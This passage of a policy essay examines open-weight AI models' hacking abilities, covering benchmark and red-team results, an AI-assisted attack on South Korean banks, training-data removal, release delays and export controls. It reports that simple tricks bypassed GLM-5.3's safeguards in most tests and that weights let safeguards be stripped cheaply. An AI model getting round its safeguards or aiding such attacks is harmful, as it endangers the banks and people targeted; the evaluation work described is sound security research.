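The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model is told about a flaw and tries to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The averages for the leading American models and the decimals in the table come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

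| | ExploitBench score | Average step reached in The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), the best open model in June | 24.4% | 11 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 17 |
| Leading American closed models | 76.2% | 28.5 |

The most serious result in ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. But K3 did complete the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two most reliable closed models. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. A real company should be harder to attack, because the simulated network had no defenders watching it and was designed with a route through it.

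The institutes turned off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

Three weeks later, on 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from further training. Outside testers have since examined it from several directions:

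- The US institute published its own assessment on 17 September and, as the House Homeland Security Committee notes, called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date.
- At Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had considered its own first model with this ability, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release five months earlier.
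- The security firm Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an open model.
- Japan's AI Safety Institute found its ability to develop attack code more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

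Anthropic sells closed models and gains if customers or governments become wary of open ones, so its findings would deserve some suspicion if no one else supported them. The other testers don't share that interest, and they agree that GLM-5.3 was a large step for open models. But only Anthropic reports how well the safeguards held. In its simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and none worked on Claude with its safeguards on.

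Better safeguards would have helped only to a limited extent, because people who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost at a few thousand dollars of computing.

GLM-5.3 still trailed the closed frontier. Barry based Epoch AI's estimate of the lag on this model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In July, UK AISI had put the lag of open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025, but warned that this didn't predict whether they would match Mythos Preview's recent jump. If Fasano and colleagues are right, an open model has now matched it.

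### The attacks on South Korean banks

All of these results come from tests. The best-known case of harm is a series of break-ins at South Korean financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that at least seven institutions lost data on at least 68,000 people, including their incomes and borrowing history.

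Officials at first said only that they believed AI agents had done some of the work, and President Lee Jae Myung spoke of "signs" of it. The American security firm CrowdStrike then published a more specific account. According to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026), CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese program that searches for weaknesses automatically, with DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program.

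So the attack involved products from at least four AI developers, two of them American. The House committees' summary, which mentions a Chinese tool powered by a DeepSeek model, is accurate but makes the case look simpler than it was. CrowdStrike had not identified the attacker, and The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) says only that the firm believed the person spoke Chinese.

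A list of the attacker's tools doesn't show how much open weights contributed. If the attacker ran DeepSeek's model on private computers, nobody could have cut off access, and publishing the weights made a difference. If the attacker bought access from DeepSeek or a hosting company, a closed model with equally weak controls would have worked as well. It also matters whether the attacker could have broken in without AI. President Lee said that AI now lets people without specialised skills hack with ease, which would make the models important, but the banks may have had weaknesses that an ordinary criminal could have found without AI.

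It is clearer that the banks are paying for the attacks, while DeepSeek and the other companies whose models the attacker used are not. Park (2026), in *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks*, reports that demand deposits at the five largest lenders fell by 3% in eleven days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. Some of that money might have moved anyway, since such deposits rise and fall for many reasons. The banks also began hiring specialists and buying AI tools to test their own defences.

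### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro with reduced hacking skill two weeks after CrowdStrike's report. Maier explains that the model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws as Moonshot gave it more post-training. Moonshot traced this to security material in the training text and security exercises among the model's practice tasks. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

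Moonshot then measured the effect on a test of its own, built from recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the program, its source code and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution. The software's usual defences are switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these results:

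| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with the security material | 90.5% |

Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. But removing the security material lowered K3's score by fewer than ten points, a small reduction compared with the 57 points that further training had added.

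All four percentages match a test of 21 tasks, with 7, 17, 18 and 19 solved. If the test was that size, removing the material lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance.

The test also seems easier than ExploitBench. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in the government institutes' assessment. K3.1 Pro's 81% score therefore doesn't mean that it could break into four out of five real targets, or that it is better than the American models that scored 76.2% on ExploitBench.

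Maier noted before the weights came out that nobody outside Moonshot could yet check the figures. Outsiders can now measure how well the released model hacks, but not the effect of the removal, because Moonshot kept the stronger version to itself.

### When does removing knowledge work?

Removing dangerous material from the training data should be a longer-lasting safeguard than teaching a model to refuse. A model trained to refuse still contains the knowledge, whereas someone who wants to restore missing knowledge has to find the material and train the model on it. But removal only works if the dangerous skill depends on material that the developer can do without.

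Hacking ability is mostly inseparable from ordinary programming skill. A programmer who understands how memory works and can find obscure faults already has much of what an attacker needs. If Moonshot's figures are right, K3.1 Pro learned most of its exploit-writing from ordinary coding practice, and Moonshot couldn't remove that ability without ruining the product it sells. Some knowledge of dangerous biological viruses is easier to separate, and a company that wants help with software or spreadsheets will hardly notice if the model lacks it. The commercial cost of removing dangerous capabilities, and so a developer's willingness to do it, will differ a lot from one danger to another.

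Removal also leaves defenders with less help. Moonshot argues that open models help people audit old software that rarely gets a security review. A model uses the same ability to find a flaw whether the user means to fix it or exploit it. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help people defend their own systems.

### Withholding for five months or two weeks

A developer can instead give a dangerous model to defenders first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, the defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. This approach works only while nobody else publishes an equally good model, and only if someone repairs the flaws.

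Z.ai held back weights for a much shorter time. Because of GLM-5.3's hacking ability, it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks and let selected security partners test the model first, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have set no date for ending this requirement.

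A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, said Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory, as far as the researcher knew, to publicly justify a delay on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence*, 2026). But the delay was within the usual range for a Chinese developer, and Z.ai may well have profited from the two weeks of exclusive sales.

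A two-week delay is long enough to find out whether a model is dangerous but too short to repair much of the world's software, so it protects people mainly if the developer is prepared to cancel the release if it is. Z.ai went ahead with its release, and within three weeks the US institute had ranked the model as the best open model yet at hacking.

Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. These systems protect the service that Z.ai runs, but people who download the weights can run the model without them.

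Moonshot would lose most of B if it withheld weights for longer, because it depends on open releases to get noticed. We should therefore expect start-ups to prefer short delays and small removals, even if their managers worry about misuse as much as Alibaba's do.

### "People can already download something similar"

The third response is to publish the weights, arguing that the model adds little to what attackers already have. OpenAI used this argument, alongside an absolute limit, when it released gpt-oss. The argument is good if an attacker could download an equally capable model today, run it at a similar cost and get the same result. In that case, withholding the new model would deprive honest users of it without protecting anyone.

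Moonshot compares K3.1 Pro with closed models. According to Maier, the company says it doesn't want open weights to extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind proprietary models that have been public for at least three months. But an attacker who uses a closed model has to get past its safeguards and can lose the account at any time. So even though OpenAI sells supervised access to a model that is better at hacking, criminals may not already have one they can use freely.

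DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash is a fairer comparison because its weights are also public. On Moonshot's test, K3.1 Pro would have beaten it with the security material left in, but scored slightly below it with the material removed. So the removal, small as it was, may have kept K3.1 Pro from becoming the best open-weight model at hacking. But if the test has only 21 tasks, the released model was one task behind DeepSeek's and the version with the security material was one ahead, and those differences are too small to rank the models.

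The first developer to publish a model with some dangerous ability can't use this argument, because nobody can yet download an equally capable model. GLM-5.3 was apparently in this position in August. Later developers can correctly say that their own releases add little danger. Almost all of the added danger therefore comes from the decision to release first, made by whichever developer is least cautious or least aware of what its model can do.

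That developer may still argue that someone else would soon have done the same. Suppose free access to a hacking ability does $100 million of harm a month. The first release adds $400 million of harm if a competitor would have published an equal model four months later, and $2.4 billion if nobody else would have done so for two years. The developer has to guess which is true, and it has an incentive to guess four months. Releasing the model may also make that guess come true, because a strong free model shrinks competitors' leads and gives them less to lose by releasing their own weights.

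### Have developers said where they would stop?

Some developers have set limits on what they will release. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated "High" would need safeguards that OpenAI can't maintain once others hold the weights, so in practice its open models have to stay below that rating. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, went further and ruled out releasing any model Meta rated high-risk until it had reduced the risk to moderate.

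Moonshot's principle, by contrast, sets no fixed limit on how dangerous a released model can be. If K3.1 Pro is acceptable because better closed models have been public for three months, then a far more dangerous Kimi model will be acceptable once OpenAI and Anthropic have sold an even better one for three months. The rule delays the spread of dangerous abilities but never stops it, and the closed developers decide how fast the limit rises. When Anthropic keeps a model from the general public, as it did with Mythos Preview, that model doesn't count towards Moonshot's comparison.

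Fixed limits also have a weakness, because a developer usually judges its own model and can revise the limit when keeping it becomes expensive. The limits are also only as good as the tests behind them. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss as an attacker would before deciding that it was below the "High" threshold. Moonshot's 81%, by contrast, applies to K3.1 Pro as released, before anyone had tried to make it more dangerous.

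## Will governments stop the release of the strongest weights?

A government that thinks an open model is too dangerous or too valuable to share can forbid its release, even if the developer would benefit from releasing it. As of early December 2026, none of China, the United States and the European Union had a general ban on open weights. China had come closest, with draft export controls that cover its largest models.

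| Place | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China | Limits on foreigners' access to the best models | Officials discussed them with companies, according to unnamed sources |
| China | Three tiers of control for open models | A scholar's proposal |
| China | Registration of certain technology exports | In force since 16 October |
| China | Export controls on 23 AI technologies | Draft; comments closed on 15 November |
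| United States | Licences to export the weights of advanced closed models | Rescinded in May 2025, before taking effect |
| United States | Licences for foreigners to use two Anthropic models | Ordered in June 2026; lifted for one of them by 8 July |
| United States | Liability for companies that host Chinese models | Reportedly under consideration in September 2026 |
| United States | House committees' recommendations on Chinese models | Advice without legal force |
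| European Union | Safety duties for models with systemic risk | Law |

### The meetings in Beijing

In July 2026 Reuters reported that China's Ministry of Commerce had been meeting AI companies to discuss limiting foreigners' access to their most advanced models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai attended, as did officials from the state planning agency, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), the Reuters story as carried by The Straits Times. The discussions covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who may fund AI start-ups. They had not settled the scope of any limits on access, which might apply only to future models.

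Some of these ideas would keep Chinese technology from competitors and have little to do with misuse. But Reuters' sources also said the authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, Anthropic's hacking model, and feared Washington might use it against China. Limits on Chinese releases would protect China only from attackers who depend on Chinese weights, not from a closed American model.

Chen Bing of Nankai University had made a more detailed proposal in May, at a roundtable held by the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court. Cheung and Wang describe three tiers:

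- Developers of basic, general-purpose models would file details with a regulator and publish freely.
- Frontier models would need a security assessment and would face export controls.
- Technology that bears on national security would generally stay closed, or be open only within a tightly controlled group.

The court only hosted the discussion, so the scheme has no legal force. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, including any whose weights could help people find weaknesses in computer systems. Taken literally, that would ban the release of almost every strong coding model.

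Western researchers have proposed tiers too. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would base release on a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of the particular case. Chen's tiers also depend on the technology's strategic value, so they could keep a harmless model closed because it contained an efficient new design.

### The export controls China drafted in October

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of controlled exports. Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains that, under existing law, companies may not export technologies the catalogue lists as prohibited, and need a licence for those it lists as restricted. They may export any other technology without a licence once they have registered the contract.

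The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the state's most sensitive class of information. Stan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the draft also sets numerical limits for large models. A model exceeds them if it took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, has more than 2 trillion parameters, or ranks among the ten most capable in the world. Stan's source is Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV.

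Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.8 and 2.4 trillion parameters, are over the size limit. The draft would not affect them, because it excludes technology that is already public. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would also make licences for open-source exports simpler to get. The ministries do not seem to have published a final version yet, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft came out.

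So far the new system has let open releases continue. Yuyuan Tantian said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". A day later Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is presumably over the size limit like K3, and published the weights as promised. Moonshot had made that promise a week after the draft appeared, so it probably did not expect officials to stop the release. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) judged in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. That may still prove right, since officials can refuse licences.

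Kotasthane and colleagues expected restrictions to begin in late 2028. If the ministries adopt the draft, Beijing will be legally able to impose restrictions well before then, even if it rarely does.

The draft would also give developers a reason to keep their weights closed, because it doesn't cover access through APIs, websites or apps. A company could sell foreigners the use of a model that it would need a licence to publish. This may have influenced Alibaba, which launched Qwen4-Max without open weights the day after the comment period closed. The model has as many parameters as Qwen3.8-Max, so it is over the limit. But Moonshot published a larger model in the same month, which suggests that commercial reasons mattered more to Alibaba than the draft did.

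The numerical limits are a poor guide to danger. For example, a limit on parameters would treat GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 alike, although GLM-5.3 is far better at hacking. The top-ten rule could catch a model like GLM-5.3, but its bar rises as models improve. It would let through a model that ranks twentieth in 2028, which may be more dangerous than the best one today. Such mistakes are serious because an open model that officials wrongly clear spreads around the world, as CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) points out.

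### What might change Beijing's mind

When Xi Jinping praised openness in July, he also told the conference to "ensure security and controllability". Webster reads the speech as a sign that the government wants both and has not decided how to balance them. He expects it to stop open releases only if the security risks outweigh the benefits and cannot be reduced another way.

Hacking is one such risk, but Webster argues that a better model would make Beijing feel less safe only if an attacker had the motive, skills and computers to harm China and lacked only the model. An engineer at Z.ai similarly told Cheung and Wang that few people can run the largest models at a threatening scale, and that the United States, which can, already has better ones. This is more reassuring about foreign governments than about criminals, who can rent servers or wait for a smaller model.

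A biological or chemical threat might have more effect. Webster thinks a demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen, even one confined to a laboratory, could alarm China's leaders into acting. They could respond without a ban, for example by making developers remove dangerous material from training data. He also says China could face the kind of recriminations it faced over Covid if people blamed a Chinese model for a cyber disaster.

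Finally, Webster suggests that officials may feel able to wait because American developers will meet new dangers first. After he wrote, Anthropic gave Beijing as clear a warning as it could expect by withholding Mythos Preview from the public in the spring, but Z.ai still published GLM-5.3 in the late summer. Z.ai had been at the ministry's meetings, so officials knew the company well. The warning seems to have affected the rules afterwards. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the October draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering vulnerabilities. If officials apply these controls only to specialised hacking tools, general models like GLM-5.3 will be exempt, but applying them to any model with those abilities would cover most good coding models.

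### American controls on American models

The United States has no rule against publishing weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which would have required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the framework two days before it was due to take effect and, as Cheung and Wang note, has not replaced it.

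In June 2026 the US government restricted access to two closed models instead. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By 8 July the government had lifted the controls on Fable after Anthropic added safeguards, but only some trusted American organisations could use Mythos.

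The episode shows that the US government is willing to act within days when it fears a model. It also shows that a closed model is much easier to control, because Anthropic could obey the order by turning off its own service.

American and Chinese officials have targeted different ways of distributing models. America's June order treated the use of a model on Anthropic's servers as an export, while its 2025 framework did not restrict published weights. China's draft covers the transfer of the model itself but not hosted services. Each approach suits the country's industry, because America's most dangerous models are available only as services and China's best are mostly available for download.

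A ban on publishing the strongest American weights would change little today, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and now Meta already keep their best models closed. It would mainly affect smaller releases such as gpt-oss and Muse Spark Open, which the government wants more of. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* calls policies that hold back American open-weight developers the greatest single potential threat to the country's lead. That seems exaggerated, because the lead depends on closed models. But it is close to the view in Congress, where the House committees put building an American alternative first among their recommendations.

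### American limits on Chinese models

The US government has talked more about stopping Americans from using Chinese weights. Lawfare reported in September that the administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. It was also considering putting Moonshot on the Entity List, which restricts a foreign company's access to American goods and technology.

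An Entity List designation would probably do little to stop downloads. Z.ai is already on the list, and Hugging Face still used Z.ai's GLM model to defend itself against an attack. The designation makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology, but an American who downloads GLM doesn't buy or send anything. Making hosts liable would have more effect, because most users of a model as large as K3 have to rent it from a cloud company, and the government can easily find large cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

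The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee grouped their November recommendations under five headings: the American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are in use, sharing information about threats, punishing illicit distillation, and setting lasting rules with allies. One recommendation would ban Chinese models from federal contract work. Most of the recommendations could not bind anyone unless Congress passed laws or agencies changed their rules.

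Limits on using a model protect the organisations that obey them from risks such as hidden flaws in the model, but they don't reduce attacks from abroad. A hacker in another country can download GLM-5.3 even if American banks are barred from using it.

### How Europe's exemption narrows

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers must do safety work but don't need permission to publish a model's weights. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to keep technical documents for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The Act exempts a developer from both duties if the model's licence lets people freely use, change and share it, and if the weights and a description of the architecture are public. The developer must still have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

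The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the figure in China's draft. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and tampering, whether or not the weights are open.

Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token, so a 30-billion-parameter model, the size of Muse Glimmer, would reach the limit only after training on about 55 trillion tokens. The exemption is therefore most useful for small models. Luong estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had already passed the limit in 2025. The largest open models of 2026 have probably passed it too.

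These duties fit open-weight models badly. A company can hardly protect a model from theft when anyone can download it, and it cannot watch for incidents on computers it doesn't control. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) finds significant gaps in how both the Act and its code of practice address such models, since many standard safeguards stop working once the weights are released. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are already published, this would in effect only remove the download page.

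Europe also has less to gain from a ban than its rules might suggest. Mistral is its only developer near the frontier, and stopping it would leave European companies with foreign models. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* warns that relying on Chinese open models already replaces one dependency with another. If Beijing began refusing licences, Europeans would have to look elsewhere for new models.

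### Why a country hesitates to act alone

A country that bans open releases loses users and influence immediately. If another country's open models are just as good, attackers use those instead, so the ban protects almost nobody.

In an example with invented numbers, two countries can each publish an equally strong model. If only one publishes, it gains $10 billion a year in business and influence, and if both publish, each gains $4 billion a year. Attackers need only one such model, so each country suffers the same harm whether one or both publish.

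| What happens | Result for a country if the harm is $6 billion | If the harm is $12 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Both publish | −$2 billion | −$8 billion |
| It publishes alone | $4 billion | −$2 billion |
| The other publishes alone | −$6 billion | −$12 billion |
| Neither publishes | 0 | 0 |

If the harm is $6 billion, each country does better by publishing regardless of what the other does, so both publish and each loses $2 billion. Both would be better off if they agreed not to publish, but each would be tempted to break the agreement. That temptation disappears once the harm exceeds $10 billion, the most a country can gain from publishing in this example. If the harm is $12 billion, a country that expects the other to hold back does better to hold back too. But if it expects the other to publish, it still does better to publish, so both may keep releasing dangerous models because neither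 trusts the other to stop.

The example assumes a second model adds no harm. If a second release would make attacks noticeably worse, a country has some reason to hold its own model back even if its rival releases one. Developers who say people can already download something similar are claiming that their release would not make attacks noticeably worse.

A ban would also affect China and the United States differently. The strongest open models are Chinese, while the strongest American models are closed, so a Chinese ban would remove most of the best free weights without any American law. Beijing has a reason to refuse, because a ban would send customers to American companies. Washington has little to offer in return on this issue, since its companies already withhold their strongest weights, as a treaty would require. A ban by both countries would also fail if a developer elsewhere, such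 as Mistral, could release an equally strong model.

### What would make parallel restrictions more likely

The two governments could end up with similar rules without negotiating. Mark Witzke, a researcher on US-China technology policy, told the *South China Morning Post* that China "may make the same calculation as the US" and decide that such models are too dangerous to release (Shen, 2026). The October draft is a step in this direction. An attack that hurt both countries would push them further, particularly if investigators showed that it depended on open weights. The bank attacks in South Korea haven't had this effect, because it is unclear how much the open models contributed.

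Agreement on which models are dangerous would help too. When American officials call a Chinese model a threat, Beijing can suspect them of protecting OpenAI's sales, and Washington can suspect that a Chinese export control is meant to keep good technology at home. Tests that both sides trusted would make these suspicions harder to maintain. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* proposes that AI safety institutes share evidence with specialist bodies such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which already studies how new technology affects its treaty. AsiaOne reports that China and the United States set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September, but it doesn't mention any talks about open weights.

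A mutual ban on publishing the strongest weights would be unusually easy to check. Governments can train models in secret, but a public release is visible within minutes, and the other side could respond by publishing a model the same day. That threat should discourage cheating for commercial gain. But retaliating would not undo the harm from a catastrophic release, and governments would find it hard to tell a deliberate breach from a leak.

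Companies that profit from open models will resist restrictions. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the July 2026 industry letter, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers lose control of them, but argues against broad restrictions. In China, Moonshot has at least as much to lose from restrictions as Nvidia.

### What a ban cannot reach

A ban would leave earlier releases in use. China's draft does not apply to technology that has entered the public domain, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

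The old models would also keep improving after a ban. Anyone with enough money and skill could train K3 further, as Anysphere did with an earlier Moonshot model, and Beijing would struggle to stop a foreign company from doing so. Over time these models would probably fall behind new closed models, which defenders could use, but they would still be as dangerous to a bank with outdated software.

Governments could still make already released weights harder to use at scale. Khawam argues that export controls can work after publication only "at the right chokepoints". For the largest models, cloud companies are an obvious chokepoint. A government could require them to refuse to run a particular model or to check who is renting their computers. This would work less well for a model that fits on a home computer, and not at all against a foreign government with its own data centres. Controls therefore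 work best before a release, when officials know least about how people will use the model.
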